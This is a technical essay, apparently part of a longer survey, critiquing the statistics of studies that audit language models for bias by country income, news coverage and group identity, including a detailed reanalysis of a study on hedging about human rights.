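An odds ratio of 0.11 is a large effect. If Claude chooses a requester from some Southern country over one from a Northern country 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. For a country ten times richer, paired with the same Northern country, the odds would be 0.44 to 1, meaning Claude would choose that country's requester about 31% of the time.

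The intervals are wide even though each model made about 57,000 decisions. If those decisions were independent, the margin of error on a simple percentage would be about 0.4 points, but Claude's interval extends about 12 points either way. The difference comes from clustering the standard errors by both Southern and Northern country, since pairs that share a country tend to shift together.

The three large models chose Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda in all or nearly all comparisons, while GPT chose Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait in only 24% to 31%. This is strong evidence against a preference based on region alone, which would make the models choose all countries in the Global South about equally often. Something that varies among these countries must affect the choices, and income is the obvious candidate. Whether choosing by need is justified is a separate question,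 discussed later.

For the small models, AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that income matters little. The data support this better for Southern countries than for Northern ones. The reported standard errors give a 95% interval for Gemma's odds ratio of 0.93 to 2.2 when the Southern country is ten times richer, which rules out a strong preference for poor countries. When the Northern country is ten times richer, the interval is 0.25 to 41, so the effect is not significant but could be very large.

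### Where the two groups overlap

The equal-income estimate depends on countries from the two groups having similar incomes, and few do. The Southern country was richer in only 6.3% of the pairs, or about 150 of 2,400. These pairs involve only a few countries, such as Qatar or the United Arab Emirates compared with Greece or Portugal. In most pairs the Northern country is far richer, and the regression extends a straight line from those pairs to the point where incomes are equal.

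GPT's fitted curve predicts that it will choose the Southern requester 35% of the time when incomes are equal, and less often when the Southern country is richer. Yet in the few pairs where the Southern country is richer, GPT chose the Southern requester at least 38% of the time. The mismatch is small compared with the uncertainty, but it suggests that the true relationship flattens near equality or that a few unusual countries affect the result. One such country is Singapore, which GPT chose in most comparisons despite its wealth.

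The ratio model also assumes that only relative income matters, so two poor countries should produce the same choice as two rich ones with the same income ratio. Gemini's estimates don't fit this well. Its coefficients are −2.34 for the Southern country's income and 1.47 for the Northern country's, so the log-odds of choosing South fall by 0.87 when both countries are ten times richer. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, this change is about 2.2 standard errors from the ratio model's prediction of zero. Gemini's 0.60 may therefore be an average of a stronger preference at lower incomes and a weaker one at higher incomes.

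No Northern country is as poor as Ethiopia, so the data can't show how a model would treat a requester from a poor Northern country. The study's comparisons at equal income therefore cover only well-off countries.

The grouping of countries creates another difficulty. The prompts name only individual countries, which the researchers sorted into Global North and South using a published list. When asked to classify the countries, GPT, Gemini and Claude agreed with the list for 90% to 92% of them. All three placed Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Hong Kong, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Taiwan in the North, while the list has them in the South.

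These disagreements matter disproportionately because most of the countries involved are among the richer ones on the Southern list. Cyprus and Malta, for example, are richer per person than Greece or Portugal. When the regression compares countries with equal incomes, some of the pairs therefore consist of two countries that the models classify as Northern. A model that does prefer the South might still show no preference within such a pair, which would pull the estimate toward 0.5. An auditor could refit the regression with each model's own classification to see whether the result changes.

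Gemma classified Singapore, Georgia, Ukraine and Hong Kong as Northern and chose them unusually often for Southern countries. But it also classified China and six Gulf states as Northern and chose them in only 4% to 12% of comparisons, so these classifications would not explain everything.

Results for the smallest countries suggest that the regression leaves out a relevant feature. Monaco and Liechtenstein ranked among the seven least-chosen of the 32 Northern countries for all five models. Their wealth could explain this for GPT, Gemini and Claude, but not for Gemma, which chose the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom 99% of the time and Monaco 30%. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that country size or perceived research capacity may play a role. Because Monaco and Liechtenstein are extremely rich, they can distort the income coefficient for Northern countries. Some of the apparent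 effect of a Northern country's wealth may arise because the models choose very small states less often, and refitting the regression without those states would show how much.

Models can confuse a country with another place of the same name. In 39% of its explanations involving Georgia, Claude noted that the word could refer to the American state. When Gemma chose Georgia, it cited closeness to the university 40% of the time, compared with 9% for other Southern countries. Leaving Georgia out changed no regression coefficient by more than 0.1, but this confusion could have badly distorted the results of an audit with ten countries instead of 112.

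### How an omitted feature distorts the income coefficient

Country size is one omitted feature, and news coverage is another. Suppose income has no effect on a model's output, while coverage has an effect of 0.5. Richer countries get more coverage, at a rate of 0.8 units of coverage per unit of income:

$$Y = 0 \times \text{Income} + 0.5 \times \text{Coverage} + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{Coverage} = 0.8 \times \text{Income} + u$$

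An auditor who has no data on coverage regresses the output on income alone. Substituting the second equation into the first shows what this regression estimates:

$$Y = 0.4 \times \text{Income} + (0.5u + \varepsilon)$$

Income appears to have an effect of 0.4, all of which belongs to coverage. This is omitted-variable bias. If $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are the true effects of income and coverage, and $\delta$ is the slope of coverage on income, the regression on income alone estimates

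$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Y, \text{Income})}{\text{Var}(\text{Income})} = \beta_I + \beta_C\,\delta$$

Each further omitted feature adds its own product to the income coefficient. Suppose each unit of conflict raises the output by 0.3, perhaps because the model favors people in war zones, and conflict falls by 0.5 for each unit of income. Omitting conflict then adds 0.3 × −0.5 = −0.15, and the apparent effect of income drops from 0.4 to 0.25. The biases can therefore partly cancel, and the auditor cannot tell from the income coefficient alone whether they have.

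Whether 0.4 is wrong depends on the estimand. If becoming richer causes a country to get more coverage, coverage is a mediator, and 0.4 is the correct total effect of income. It is biased if the auditor interprets it as a response to income itself, or if something else, such as speaking English, raises both income and coverage.

The formula also shows how strong an omitted feature must be to account for a result. Claude's coefficient for the Southern country's income is −2.19. A feature that rises by 0.8 units for each tenfold increase in income would have to lower the log-odds by about 2.7 per unit to account for the whole coefficient. This is a rough guide because the formula is exact only for linear regression. In logistic regression, omitting a strong predictor changes the other coefficients even if it is unrelated to the other predictors.

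Some candidates for such features appear in the gatekeeping study. When the models explained why they had chosen a Southern requester, they cited political instability and economic sanctions as well as low income and weak academic infrastructure. Such explanations can be unreliable, but these show that a country name can bring up conflict as easily as poverty.

### Correlated predictors and too few countries

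The natural response is to add coverage and conflict to the regression. This removes their bias but makes the estimates less precise, because the features tend to move together, a problem known as collinearity. For $n$ countries, the standard error of the income coefficient is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat{\beta}_1) \approx \frac{\sigma}{s_1\sqrt{n\,(1 - R_1^2)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the outputs that the regression leaves unexplained, $s_1$ is the standard deviation of income, and $R_1^2$ is the share of the variation in income that the other predictors explain. The factor $1/(1-R_1^2)$ is the variance inflation factor. If income and coverage have a correlation of 0.9, then $R_1^2 = 0.81$ and the variance of the estimated income coefficient is 5.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated. An estimate from 75 countries is then about as precise as one from 14 countries would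 be if the two were unrelated.

Adding prompts can't make up for this, and adding countries can't either, because the United Nations has only 193 members. Language often limits the number of countries further. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) regresses each model's score for a country jointly on the volume of digital text from that country and the distance of its vocabulary from that of Spain. A joint regression is the right design for separating the two predictors, but each regression has only 21 data points.

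In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) had models predict what share of other people the residents of each country think are willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. They then regressed the predictions for 125 countries on eight country characteristics, including GDP per person and the Human Development Index, which is partly based on national income. For Llama 4 Maverick, the coefficient was 0.204 for GDP (standard error 0.097) and 0.007 for the index (standard error 0.125). Of the two, only GDP was statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the index runs from about −0.24 to 0.25, so we can't conclude that GDP affects the model's predictions and human development does not.

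Collinearity makes the combined effect of two features much less uncertain than their separate effects. If their correlation is 0.9 and both are in standard units, the standard error of the difference between their coefficients is 4.4 times that of their sum. An auditor can then estimate fairly precisely how much the output changes when a country is both richer and more covered in the news, but not which of the two is responsible. The auditor should report the joint effect and state that the separate effects could not be estimated precisely. Dropping one of the predictors would give a smaller standard error but bring back the omitted-variable bias.

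Choosing countries where these variables diverge can help separate their effects. Wealthy Gulf states separate income from membership of the Global South, and poor countries that are constantly in the news would separate income from coverage. But the result then depends on a few unusual countries, and anything else they share could also explain it. Stating an income in the prompt and varying it independently of the country, as in the crossed designs described earlier, avoids this problem for income.

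### Studies that test one indicator at a time

Many studies correlate a model's outputs with one indicator at a time, such as GDP or internet access, rather than running a joint regression. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), a study of human rights questions, for example, tests total GDP and GDP per person separately. Such a correlation shows that a disparity follows a pattern, which may be worth knowing, but it does not show which feature of the countries the model responds to.

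He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models whether a user should accept a given sum for a 60-minute delay to an appointment, changing only the user's country. They raised the offers from $1 to $25 and estimated the amount at which each model's answer switched from "no" to "yes". This amount averaged $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa.

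In separate regressions, GDP per person explained 64% of the variation between countries in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers, and mean income explained 82%. The figures for GLM-5.2 were similar, at 54% and 84%. Each model's shares add up to more than 100% because GDP and mean income largely account for the same variation. He and colleagues acknowledge that using one variable at a time is a limitation. The closer fit of mean income is plausible, since an hour's delay costs people roughly what they could have earned. But a close fit could also arise if the models responded to something closely correlated with household income, such as the cost of living.

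A regression's errors can reveal a missing feature. No South American country received more than its GDP predicted from either DeepSeek or GLM, while 83% of countries in Oceania did for DeepSeek and 69% did for GLM. These models may respond to continent as well as income. Alternatively, the relationship with GDP may be curved. South American countries mostly have middle incomes, and a straight line fitted to a curve is wrong in the middle. Plotting the errors against GDP would help distinguish these explanations.

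The choice of indicator can also hide a confounding variable, such as population. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, had six models choose between otherwise identical candidates from different regions of China. Across 31 regions, the share of work-related choices that a region won had an average correlation of 0.76 with its GDP, 0.71 with its number of broadband users and 0.51 with its income per person. Total GDP and the number of broadband users grow with population, unlike income per person, so these correlations could reflect a preference for large, well-known provinces rather than for economically developed and digitally connected ones.

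Thirty-one regions are also too few to rank the indicators. In a sample that small, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.88. The six models each made about 10,000 comparisons, but this adds little precision. The models largely agreed on work decisions, with an average correlation of 0.85, so their results are closer to repeated measurements of one pattern than to six independent tests.

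Other studies measure where models are accurate rather than whom they favor. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had nine models simulate how people in 59 countries would answer a values survey. Most models were more accurate for countries with higher GDP per person, more internet use, more innovation, better governance and a more individualistic culture. Jian and colleagues tested 15 such indicators separately and rightly describe the results as "diagnostic associations rather than causal estimates". Rich countries tend to score higher on most of these indicators, so the many significant results may reflect only one or two underlying differences.

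Powdthavee and Geiger draw a causal conclusion that their correlations don't establish. The four models they tested made smaller errors in countries with more internet access and higher GDP. Internet access explained 8% to 24% of the variation in error, and GDP explained 11% to 27%. They attribute this to the overrepresentation of rich, connected countries in training data, which may well be correct, but they didn't measure training data.

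The researchers also ran an experiment that tests causes more directly. In prompts that stated each country's GDP and other characteristics, they attached the wrong country name or reversed the GDP figures. Neither change altered the average error by as much as one percentage point, whereas reversing the figure for people's own willingness to contribute raised it significantly for three of the four models. This suggests that neither the name nor the GDP figure mattered much once the prompt stated the most informative fact. The result is not conclusive, because predictions can move in both directions and leave the average error unchanged. It also provides little evidence about prompts that give only a country name, where the models have nothing else to rely on.

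### Measuring news coverage separately from conflict

News coverage is harder to measure than income, and conflict complicates the measurement because wars attract coverage. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) divides the number of English-language articles about conflict in GDELT by the number of conflict events in ACLED for 22 countries from 2020 to 2026. The ratio ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, a 224-fold gap. Ukraine had the most total coverage, about 1.1 million articles, but it also had the most events, so its ratio was only 4.21.

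These figures are an imperfect measure of what a model has learned. GDELT mostly misses reporting in languages such as Burmese and Hausa, although English text also makes up much of the training data. An article count doesn't measure how detailed the coverage is. ACLED relies partly on news reports and misses events in places with little media access, so Nemkova argues that the true gap is probably larger.

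The ratio is useful for describing neglect but less suitable as a predictor in a regression. On a logarithmic scale it is a difference:

$$\log\frac{\text{Articles}}{\text{Events}} = \log \text{Articles} - \log \text{Events}$$

Using the ratio of news articles to conflict events as a single predictor forces articles and events to have equal and opposite effects on the output. A country can also have a high ratio because it has little conflict. Poland and Belarus, which had almost no conflict events, are among the four countries with the highest ratios. Entering articles and events as two predictors allows their effects to be estimated separately.

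Nemkova gave two models only a country name and a date and asked them to predict whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 test cases from the seven countries with the least coverage per event. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage per event, and missed the five escalations that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting.

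The results are consistent with that conclusion, but they do not show that coverage determines the categories. The seven neglected countries include Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, which are also very poor and have had long wars. Violence escalated in 25% of the cases from neglected countries and 4% of those from heavily covered ones, so a model using only each country's history of conflict would produce differences in the same direction.

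In the middle group of 11 countries, escalation was almost as common as in the neglected countries, at 22%, yet Llama predicted it in only about 64% of cases. The escalation rate alone therefore can't explain why Llama always predicted escalation for the neglected countries. News coverage, poverty or the severity of the wars might explain it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers only 22 countries and its analysis includes no income data.

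Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that a disaster in Africa needed about 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage on US television news. In a later study, *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether geography or wealth was responsible for differences in coverage. They matched 27,441 articles to 470 disasters and terrorist attacks in early 2020, then fitted a joint regression of the average number of US articles per disaster in each of 128 countries on deaths, GDP, trade, region and other factors. Coverage increased with deaths and GDP. With those in the regression, there was no significant difference for Africa.

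Cai and colleagues conclude that GDP, rather than geography, explains why disasters in Africa get less coverage. Africa's coefficient was not significant, which may only mean that the estimate was imprecise, but it was positive, so the data give no sign of a remaining penalty. Their choice of predictors is a bigger concern. To deal with collinearity, they started from 47 candidates and added whichever most improved the model at each step. When two candidates are highly correlated, this procedure may keep one and drop the other by chance, and significance tests on the predictors it keeps then make the results look more certain than they are.

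The finding matters for audits because it shows that coverage depends on both wealth and the severity of events. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) finds a similar link to wealth in AI datasets, where countries with a larger share of world GDP generally appear more often in the text that accompanies images. The slope $\delta$ in the bias formula is therefore unlikely to be zero, and a regression of model outputs on income alone will probably pick up some effect of coverage.

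None of these studies regresses model outputs on coverage, conflict and income together. Such a regression would need enough countries, and its coefficients would need careful interpretation because war makes countries poorer and brings reporters, and wealth brings more coverage. With all three features included, the conflict coefficient leaves out the effects of war that occur through poverty and coverage, and the income coefficient leaves out the effects of wealth that occur through coverage. An auditor who wants the total effect of conflict should leave out income and coverage and adjust for features that come before the war, such as population and region.

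Researchers can change coverage, unlike income or conflict, by training a model on more text. Jian and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six versions that had received further training on a mixture of English and one other language. Average accuracy improved for speakers of all six languages. The average gain for Arabic was about 1.6%, with results for individual countries ranging from a loss of about 1.2% in Jordan to a gain of 3.4% in Morocco. All seven models received the same instruction tuning, but only the six versions had further training on text beforehand, so some of the improvement may come from more training in general. A version trained further on the same amount of text, all in English, would show how much comes from the added language.

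## Whether identity predicts outputs better than group characteristics

Regressions on income or news coverage test features that many countries share. A model might instead treat particular groups in ways that no shared feature explains. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, which Rafiya Javed and colleagues presented at the FAccT conference in 2026, concludes that this is the main pattern in answers to questions about human rights. It found that the identity named in a prompt was more strongly associated with the answers than armed conflict, statelessness or GDP were. But this comparison favors identity however the model behaves, because chance inflates the measure of association when there are many groups, and because a group's identity already determines its conflict level, statelessness and GDP.

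### Human rights questions about 205 identities

Javed and colleagues wrote 23 yes-or-no questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether a group should have the right to own property or to seek asylum. They asked seven models each question about 205 identities. Most were nationalities, and eleven were stateless groups, including Kurds, Rohingya and Catalans. The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, and the open-weight Mistral-7B. Because these rights belong to everyone, the researchers expected a "yes" every time.

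They measured three ways a response could fall short. A response shows simplified non-affirmation if it does not contain the word "yes", and non-affirmation if it does not mean yes. It shows hedging if it mentions an opposing view, even a minimized or implicit one, unless only to refute it. Two language models judged responses on the last two measures, and a response counted only if both flagged it.

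Failures were rare in most models. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged at least once for 2.4% of identities and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 28.6%. The researchers used the statistic Cramér's V to measure how strongly each behavior depended on identity, conflict level and statelessness. V was about 0.2 or higher for identity in every model and measure, and mostly below 0.1 for the other two. They tested GDP with a different statistic, which can't be compared with V, and found few significant differences. They concluded that the biases are tied to specific identities and that group characteristics do not capture them.

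### Chi-square, Cramér's V and the number of groups

Both statistics start from a table with one row per group and one column per outcome, here "hedged" and "not hedged". If $O$ is the number of responses observed in a cell of the table, and $E$ is the number expected there if every group had the same rate, then for $n$ responses, $r$ rows and $c$ columns

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\text{all cells}} \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}}$$

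Cramér's V is 0 when every group has the same rate. Textbooks give its maximum as 1, but Hamada (2025) disputes this in *On the maximum of Cramér's V*.

Groups almost never have exactly the same rate in a sample, even if the model treats them identically. When group and outcome are unrelated, chi-square averages about $(r-1)(c-1)$, its degrees of freedom. With two outcomes, chance alone therefore produces a V of roughly

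$$V_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{r-1}{n}}$$

With 205 identities and 23 questions, there are 4,715 responses. Chance alone would then produce a Cramér's V of about 0.21 for identity, 0.025 for the four conflict levels, and 0.015 for statelessness, which has only two levels. A V of 0.2 for identity and a V of 0.02 for conflict can therefore both mean no association.

GPT-4.1 Mini shows this most clearly. It hedged on seven responses, each about a different identity, so there was no concentration on any group. If $k$ of $r$ identities are hedged exactly once each, then

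$$\chi^2 = \frac{r-k}{1-k/n}$$

For 205 identities and seven hedges, chi-square is 198.3 and V is 0.205. The study reports 197.3 and 0.205. Its chi-square values fit 204 identities and 4,692 responses, but the difference is too small to matter. No other arrangement of seven hedges could give a lower V, so the value that appears to show a moderate dependence on identity is the smallest possible.

### Correcting for chance

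Bergsma, in *A bias-correction for Cramér's V and Tschuprow's T* (2013), proposes subtracting the part of chi-square that chance would produce. The correction improves accuracy most in large tables with few data, like this one:

$$\tilde{V} = \sqrt{\frac{\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\chi^2}{n} - \frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{n-1}\right)}{\min(\tilde{r}-1,\,\tilde{c}-1)}}$$

$$\tilde{r} = r - \frac{(r-1)^2}{n-1}, \qquad \tilde{c} = c - \frac{(c-1)^2}{n-1}$$

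For Gemini 2.5 Pro's hedging, chi-square is 452.9, and 452.9/4,692 is 0.0965. Subtracting the amount expected by chance, 203/4,691 or 0.0433, leaves 0.0532. The correction then divides this by a number almost exactly equal to 1, because there are only two outcomes, so the corrected V is the square root of 0.0532, or 0.23. The table shows the other factors for two of the models, with the same correction.

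| Factor in hedging | V from chance alone | GPT-4.1 Mini, reported | GPT-4.1 Mini, corrected | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported | Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.21 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Question | 0.07 | 0.109 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Statelessness | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.08 |
| Conflict level | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.04 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro does hedge more about some identities than others. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the apparent dependence on identity disappears, and only the question seems to matter. The gap between question and identity is even larger for its simplified non-affirmation, where V was 0.565 for the question and 0.203 for identity, slightly below the chance level. So even on the reported figures, the study's description of identity as "the strongest predictor of these behaviors" is wrong for that model.

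V also makes some large differences look small. The reported statistics imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged in 97 responses, including 18 of the 253 about stateless groups. Its hedging rate was therefore 7.1% for stateless groups and 1.8% for all other identities. This fourfold difference gives a V of only 0.08 because hedging is rare and stateless groups make up about 5% of the data.

### Misprinted p-values and rare events

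Some of the study's p-values do not match its chi-square values. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the p-values for the three measures should be about 0.60, 0.83 and 0.67, but the paper lists 0.059, 0.083 and 0.067, which makes results that are far from significant look almost significant. For Claude Sonnet 4's simplified non-affirmation, the paper lists a p-value of 0.076, but a chi-square of 407.9 corresponds to around 10⁻¹⁵, so a significant result looks non-significant. For Claude Opus 4.1's non-affirmation, the paper repeats GPT-4.1's chi-square of 266.3, although the reported V of 0.285 implies about 381.

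Even correctly calculated p-values would be unreliable here, because the chi-square test is an approximation that needs enough expected events in each cell. Cochran's rule of thumb, as given in *A new correlation coefficient between categorical, ordinal and interval variables* (2018), requires an expected count of at least 5 in 80% of cells and at least 1 in every cell. The expected number of hedges per identity was 0.03 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 23 questions per identity, a model would have to hedge in about 22% of its responses for the expected count to reach 5.

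With so few events, the p-values are easy to calculate exactly. GPT-4.1 failed to affirm a right six times, twice for Catalans and once each for four other identities. The study reports a p-value of 0.0019, but if six events fall at random on 204 identities, the chance that at least two land on the same one is about 7%. Claude Sonnet 4's six hedges follow the same pattern, so their p-value is also about 0.07 instead of the reported 0.035. Claude Opus 4.1 hedged nine times, twice about Israel, which has a probability of roughly 0.15 instead of the reported 0.036.

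The study reported that hedging depended significantly on identity in four models. Under the exact calculation, two of those results are no longer significant, GPT-4.1's becomes borderline, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's remains strong. Some of the other results also remain significant, including those for the two Claude models on simplified non-affirmation and for Mistral on both non-affirmation measures.

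The agreement between the two judges is also less reassuring because hedging is rare. They agreed on hedging for 99.5% of GPT-4.1 Mini's responses and 96.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If these are simple percentages of all responses, the judges disagreed on about 23 of GPT-4.1 Mini's responses and both flagged only seven. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they disagreed on about 150 and both flagged 97. The judges could also see which group each response was about, so they might have introduced some of the disparity. The researchers hid the identities from the human raters whose labels they used to design the judges' instructions, and could have hidden them from the judges too.

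### Identity contains its characteristics

The comparison is unfair even after correcting for chance, because a group's identity determines its characteristics. Someone who knows that a prompt concerns Kurds also knows that it concerns a stateless group, and someone who knows that it concerns Norwegians can look up Norway's GDP and conflict level. Identity therefore predicts outputs at least as well as these characteristics do, alone or combined.

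The formulas show why. With two outcomes, $V^2 = \chi^2/n$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that differences between groups account for. Sorting the identities by a characteristic, such as statelessness, splits identity's chi-square into two parts:

$$\chi^2_{\text{identity}} = \chi^2_{\text{characteristic}} + \chi^2_{\text{within}}$$

The second part measures differences between identities that share a characteristic. It can't be negative, so V for identity is at least as high as V for the characteristic.

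Suppose a model hedges on 20% of questions about stateless groups and 1% of questions about other groups, and the group's identity has no other effect on hedging. With the study's sample, Cramér's V would be about 0.30 for statelessness and 0.36 for identity. An auditor who only compared these values would conclude that identity mattered more, even though only statelessness affected the hedging.

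A better comparison is how much of identity's association, beyond chance, the characteristic accounts for. Subtracting the degrees of freedom from each chi-square gives a rough estimate:

$$\text{Share} \approx \frac{\chi^2_{\text{characteristic}} - \text{df}_{\text{characteristic}}}{\chi^2_{\text{identity}} - \text{df}_{\text{identity}}}$$

Whether a group is stateless accounts for (148.6 − 1)/(407.9 − 203), or 72%, of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4's simplified non-affirmation that the study attributes to specific identities. The figure is 37% for Claude Opus 4.1 and only 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's hedging, so most of Gemini's variation between identities has some other source.

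Statelessness may not be the cause even in Claude Sonnet 4. In the study's published example, the question about a stateless group begins "Should people who are", while the one about a nationality begins "Should people from". It is also unclear which country is meant when a question asks whether Catalans may return to "their country". The models may be responding to the wording or to disputes over independence, rather than to a group's legal status.

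### Shuffling labels and comparing identities

The data allow a better analysis in two steps. The first is a permutation test of whether identity matters at all. The auditor randomly reassigns the identity labels among the responses to each question, recalculates chi-square, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a chi-square at least as large as the original. SciPy, a widely used software library, includes a simpler version of this test, suggested in its documentation for tables with small totals.

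Shuffling within each question matters because some questions attract far more hedging than others. In a variant of the experiment that asked whether groups should be *denied* each right, GPT-4.1's chi-square for hedging was 160.5. This is consistent with the model hedging exactly once for each of 45 identities, a more even spread than chance would usually produce. The evenness would be explained if one question drew most of the hedges. An ordinary shuffle would assign several hedges to the same identity, which can't happen when they all come from one question.

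To test a characteristic such as conflict level, the auditor should shuffle it among whole identities, keeping each identity's 23 responses together. The study treated every response as independent evidence about conflict and reported a p-value of 0.012 for the association between conflict level and Gemini 2.5 Pro's hedging. An approximate calculation that treats each identity as one unit gives a higher p-value, about 0.2, because countries differ so much that any grouping of them would pick up some of the differences. The association with statelessness is much stronger and would probably remain significant under this test.

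The second step is a multilevel model, which estimates how much identities truly differ after allowing for chance. Let $y_{iq}$ be 1 if the model hedges on question $q$ about identity $i$. The starting model gives each question its own baseline $\theta_q$ and each identity its own deviation $u_i$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(y_{iq}=1) = \theta_q + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma_0^2)$$

The auditor then adds the characteristics:

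$$\text{logit}\,P(y_{iq}=1) = \theta_q + \beta_1\text{Conflict}_i + \beta_2\text{Stateless}_i + \beta_3\log\text{GDP}_i + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma_1^2)$$

The characteristics account for a proportion $1 - \sigma_1^2/\sigma_0^2$ of the variation between identities. For example, if the variance falls from 1.0 to 0.3, they account for 70%. Javed and colleagues tested each characteristic separately in both the main text and the appendices, and never combined them in one model.

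Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, did this kind of analysis for languages. They evaluated seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. Languages typically differed by 7.8 percentage points of accuracy on knowledge tests and 8.8 on reasoning tests. These differences fell to 3.5 and 2.1 points after they accounted for each language's script, family, available resources and distance from English. These features explained an estimated 79% of the variance between languages on knowledge tests and 92% on reasoning tests, though the 90% intervals were wide (57–93% and 73–99%).

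Simply comparing how well language and its features predict outputs would have favored language here too, because each language has only one script and family. The before-and-after comparison shows that most of the difference between languages is associated with measurable features. Those features still may not be causes, as Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge. Script and family can also come close to identifying a language, since some scripts are used by only one major language. With enough categories, an auditor could "explain" all the variation while learning little.

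The same method works for yes-or-no outcomes outside AI. *Intersectional inequalities in healthcare utilisation in informal settlements in Freetown, Sierra Leone* grouped households by combinations of social characteristics, fitted a logistic model with only the groups, and then added the characteristics. Because those characteristics define the groups, any remaining differences between groups must come from combinations of the characteristics or from chance. Remaining differences between national identities are harder to interpret because the identities differ in many ways besides the characteristics in the model.

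### What the remaining variation could mean

In the human rights data, the variation that remains after controlling for conflict, statelessness and GDP could come from unmeasured features, a poorly fitted relationship (such as a straight line fitted to a curve), or the AI model's response to the name itself. As with omitted-variable bias, the auditor can rule out only the explanations that the data include.

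Political freedom is one plausible missing feature. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged most about Cuba and Singapore, with six hedges each, and the top ten identities also included Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and China. None of these countries has a conflict rating or counts as stateless in the study, but all restrict political rights to some degree. The question about the right to take part in elections drew the most hedging on average. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that ten commercial models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticize governments that Freedom House rates as repressive. An auditor could add Freedom House ratings to the multilevel model and see how much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining variation disappears.

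Another feature that may matter is a country's size, or how rarely it appears in the training data. Mistral most often failed to affirm the rights of Sahrawis and people from the Marshall Islands, Comoros and Iceland. Iceland is rich and Comoros is poor, but both are small. Mistral's failures were strongly related to total GDP. The main text also reports a significant relationship with GDP per person, but the appendix shows none.

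Separating the effect of a country's name from that of an unmeasured feature of the country requires another experiment. Swapping two names for the same country, such as Burma and Myanmar or Swaziland and Eswatini, leaves its conflict, wealth and politics unchanged. If the swap changed outputs more than an edit that preserves the prompt's meaning does, it would show that the name matters, although the older names have political associations of their own.

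The multilevel model also needs enough events. GPT-4.1 Mini's seven hedges are too few to estimate three coefficients and a variance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 might be enough for a rough estimate. Stateless groups have no national GDP, so the auditor would have to leave them out of that part of the analysis or assign them a value.

### Rewording the questions

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other wordings, one that began each question with "Given their history" and one that asked whether the group should be denied the right. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro's hedging, with V corrected for chance.

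| Wording | Identities hedged at least once | Chi-square for identity | Corrected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.6% | 452.9 | 0.23 |
| "Given their history" | 52.9% | 445.4 | 0.23 |
| "Be denied the right" | 10.2% | 312.0 | 0.15 |

Mentioning history made hedging much more common without making it depend more on identity. Across all seven models, hedging depended significantly on identity with the history wording, though the sparse-data problem still applies to models that hedged rarely. With the "denied" wording, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's hedging did. (The caption of that table says all the models did, apparently because it repeats the caption of the previous one.)

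These results support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro's disparity does not depend on one wording, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. "Given their history" evokes wars, occupations and past governments, so we would expect more hedging if those associations matter. But the phrase may also suggest that the question is controversial, whichever group it concerns. Testing a similar opening with no historical content, such as "Given their situation", would help distinguish these explanations.

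### Steering the model away from a group

Javed and colleagues also tried to reduce the disparities by changing Mistral's internal representations, which isn't possible with the closed models. Steering adds a vector, a list of numbers that stands for some concept, to the model's internal activity as it produces a response. Users of their steering tool, *LLM Steer*, choose a text, a layer of the model and a strength, and find good settings by "trial and error", according to its PyPI page. The researchers used a strength of −0.2 to steer away from the group and 0.2 to steer toward "fairness". They also tried orthogonalization, which removes the group's direction from the representation.

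Group steering reduced all three behaviors on average across identities. Among the worst-affected 10% of identities, group steering worked best, either alone or combined with fairness steering. Both methods that used orthogonalization did worse than no intervention. When the researchers then asked for the capitals of the 20 countries with the worst results, Mistral made new errors after orthogonalization but not after group steering.

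Steering intervenes only on the model's internal state and leaves the prompt the same, so if non-affirmation falls, something in the steered direction probably affects the answer. But a vector made from the words "people from Nauru", like the name in a prompt, may carry everything the model associates with Nauru, including its size, poverty and remoteness. Steering away from it therefore can't show whether the label or one of its associations was responsible.

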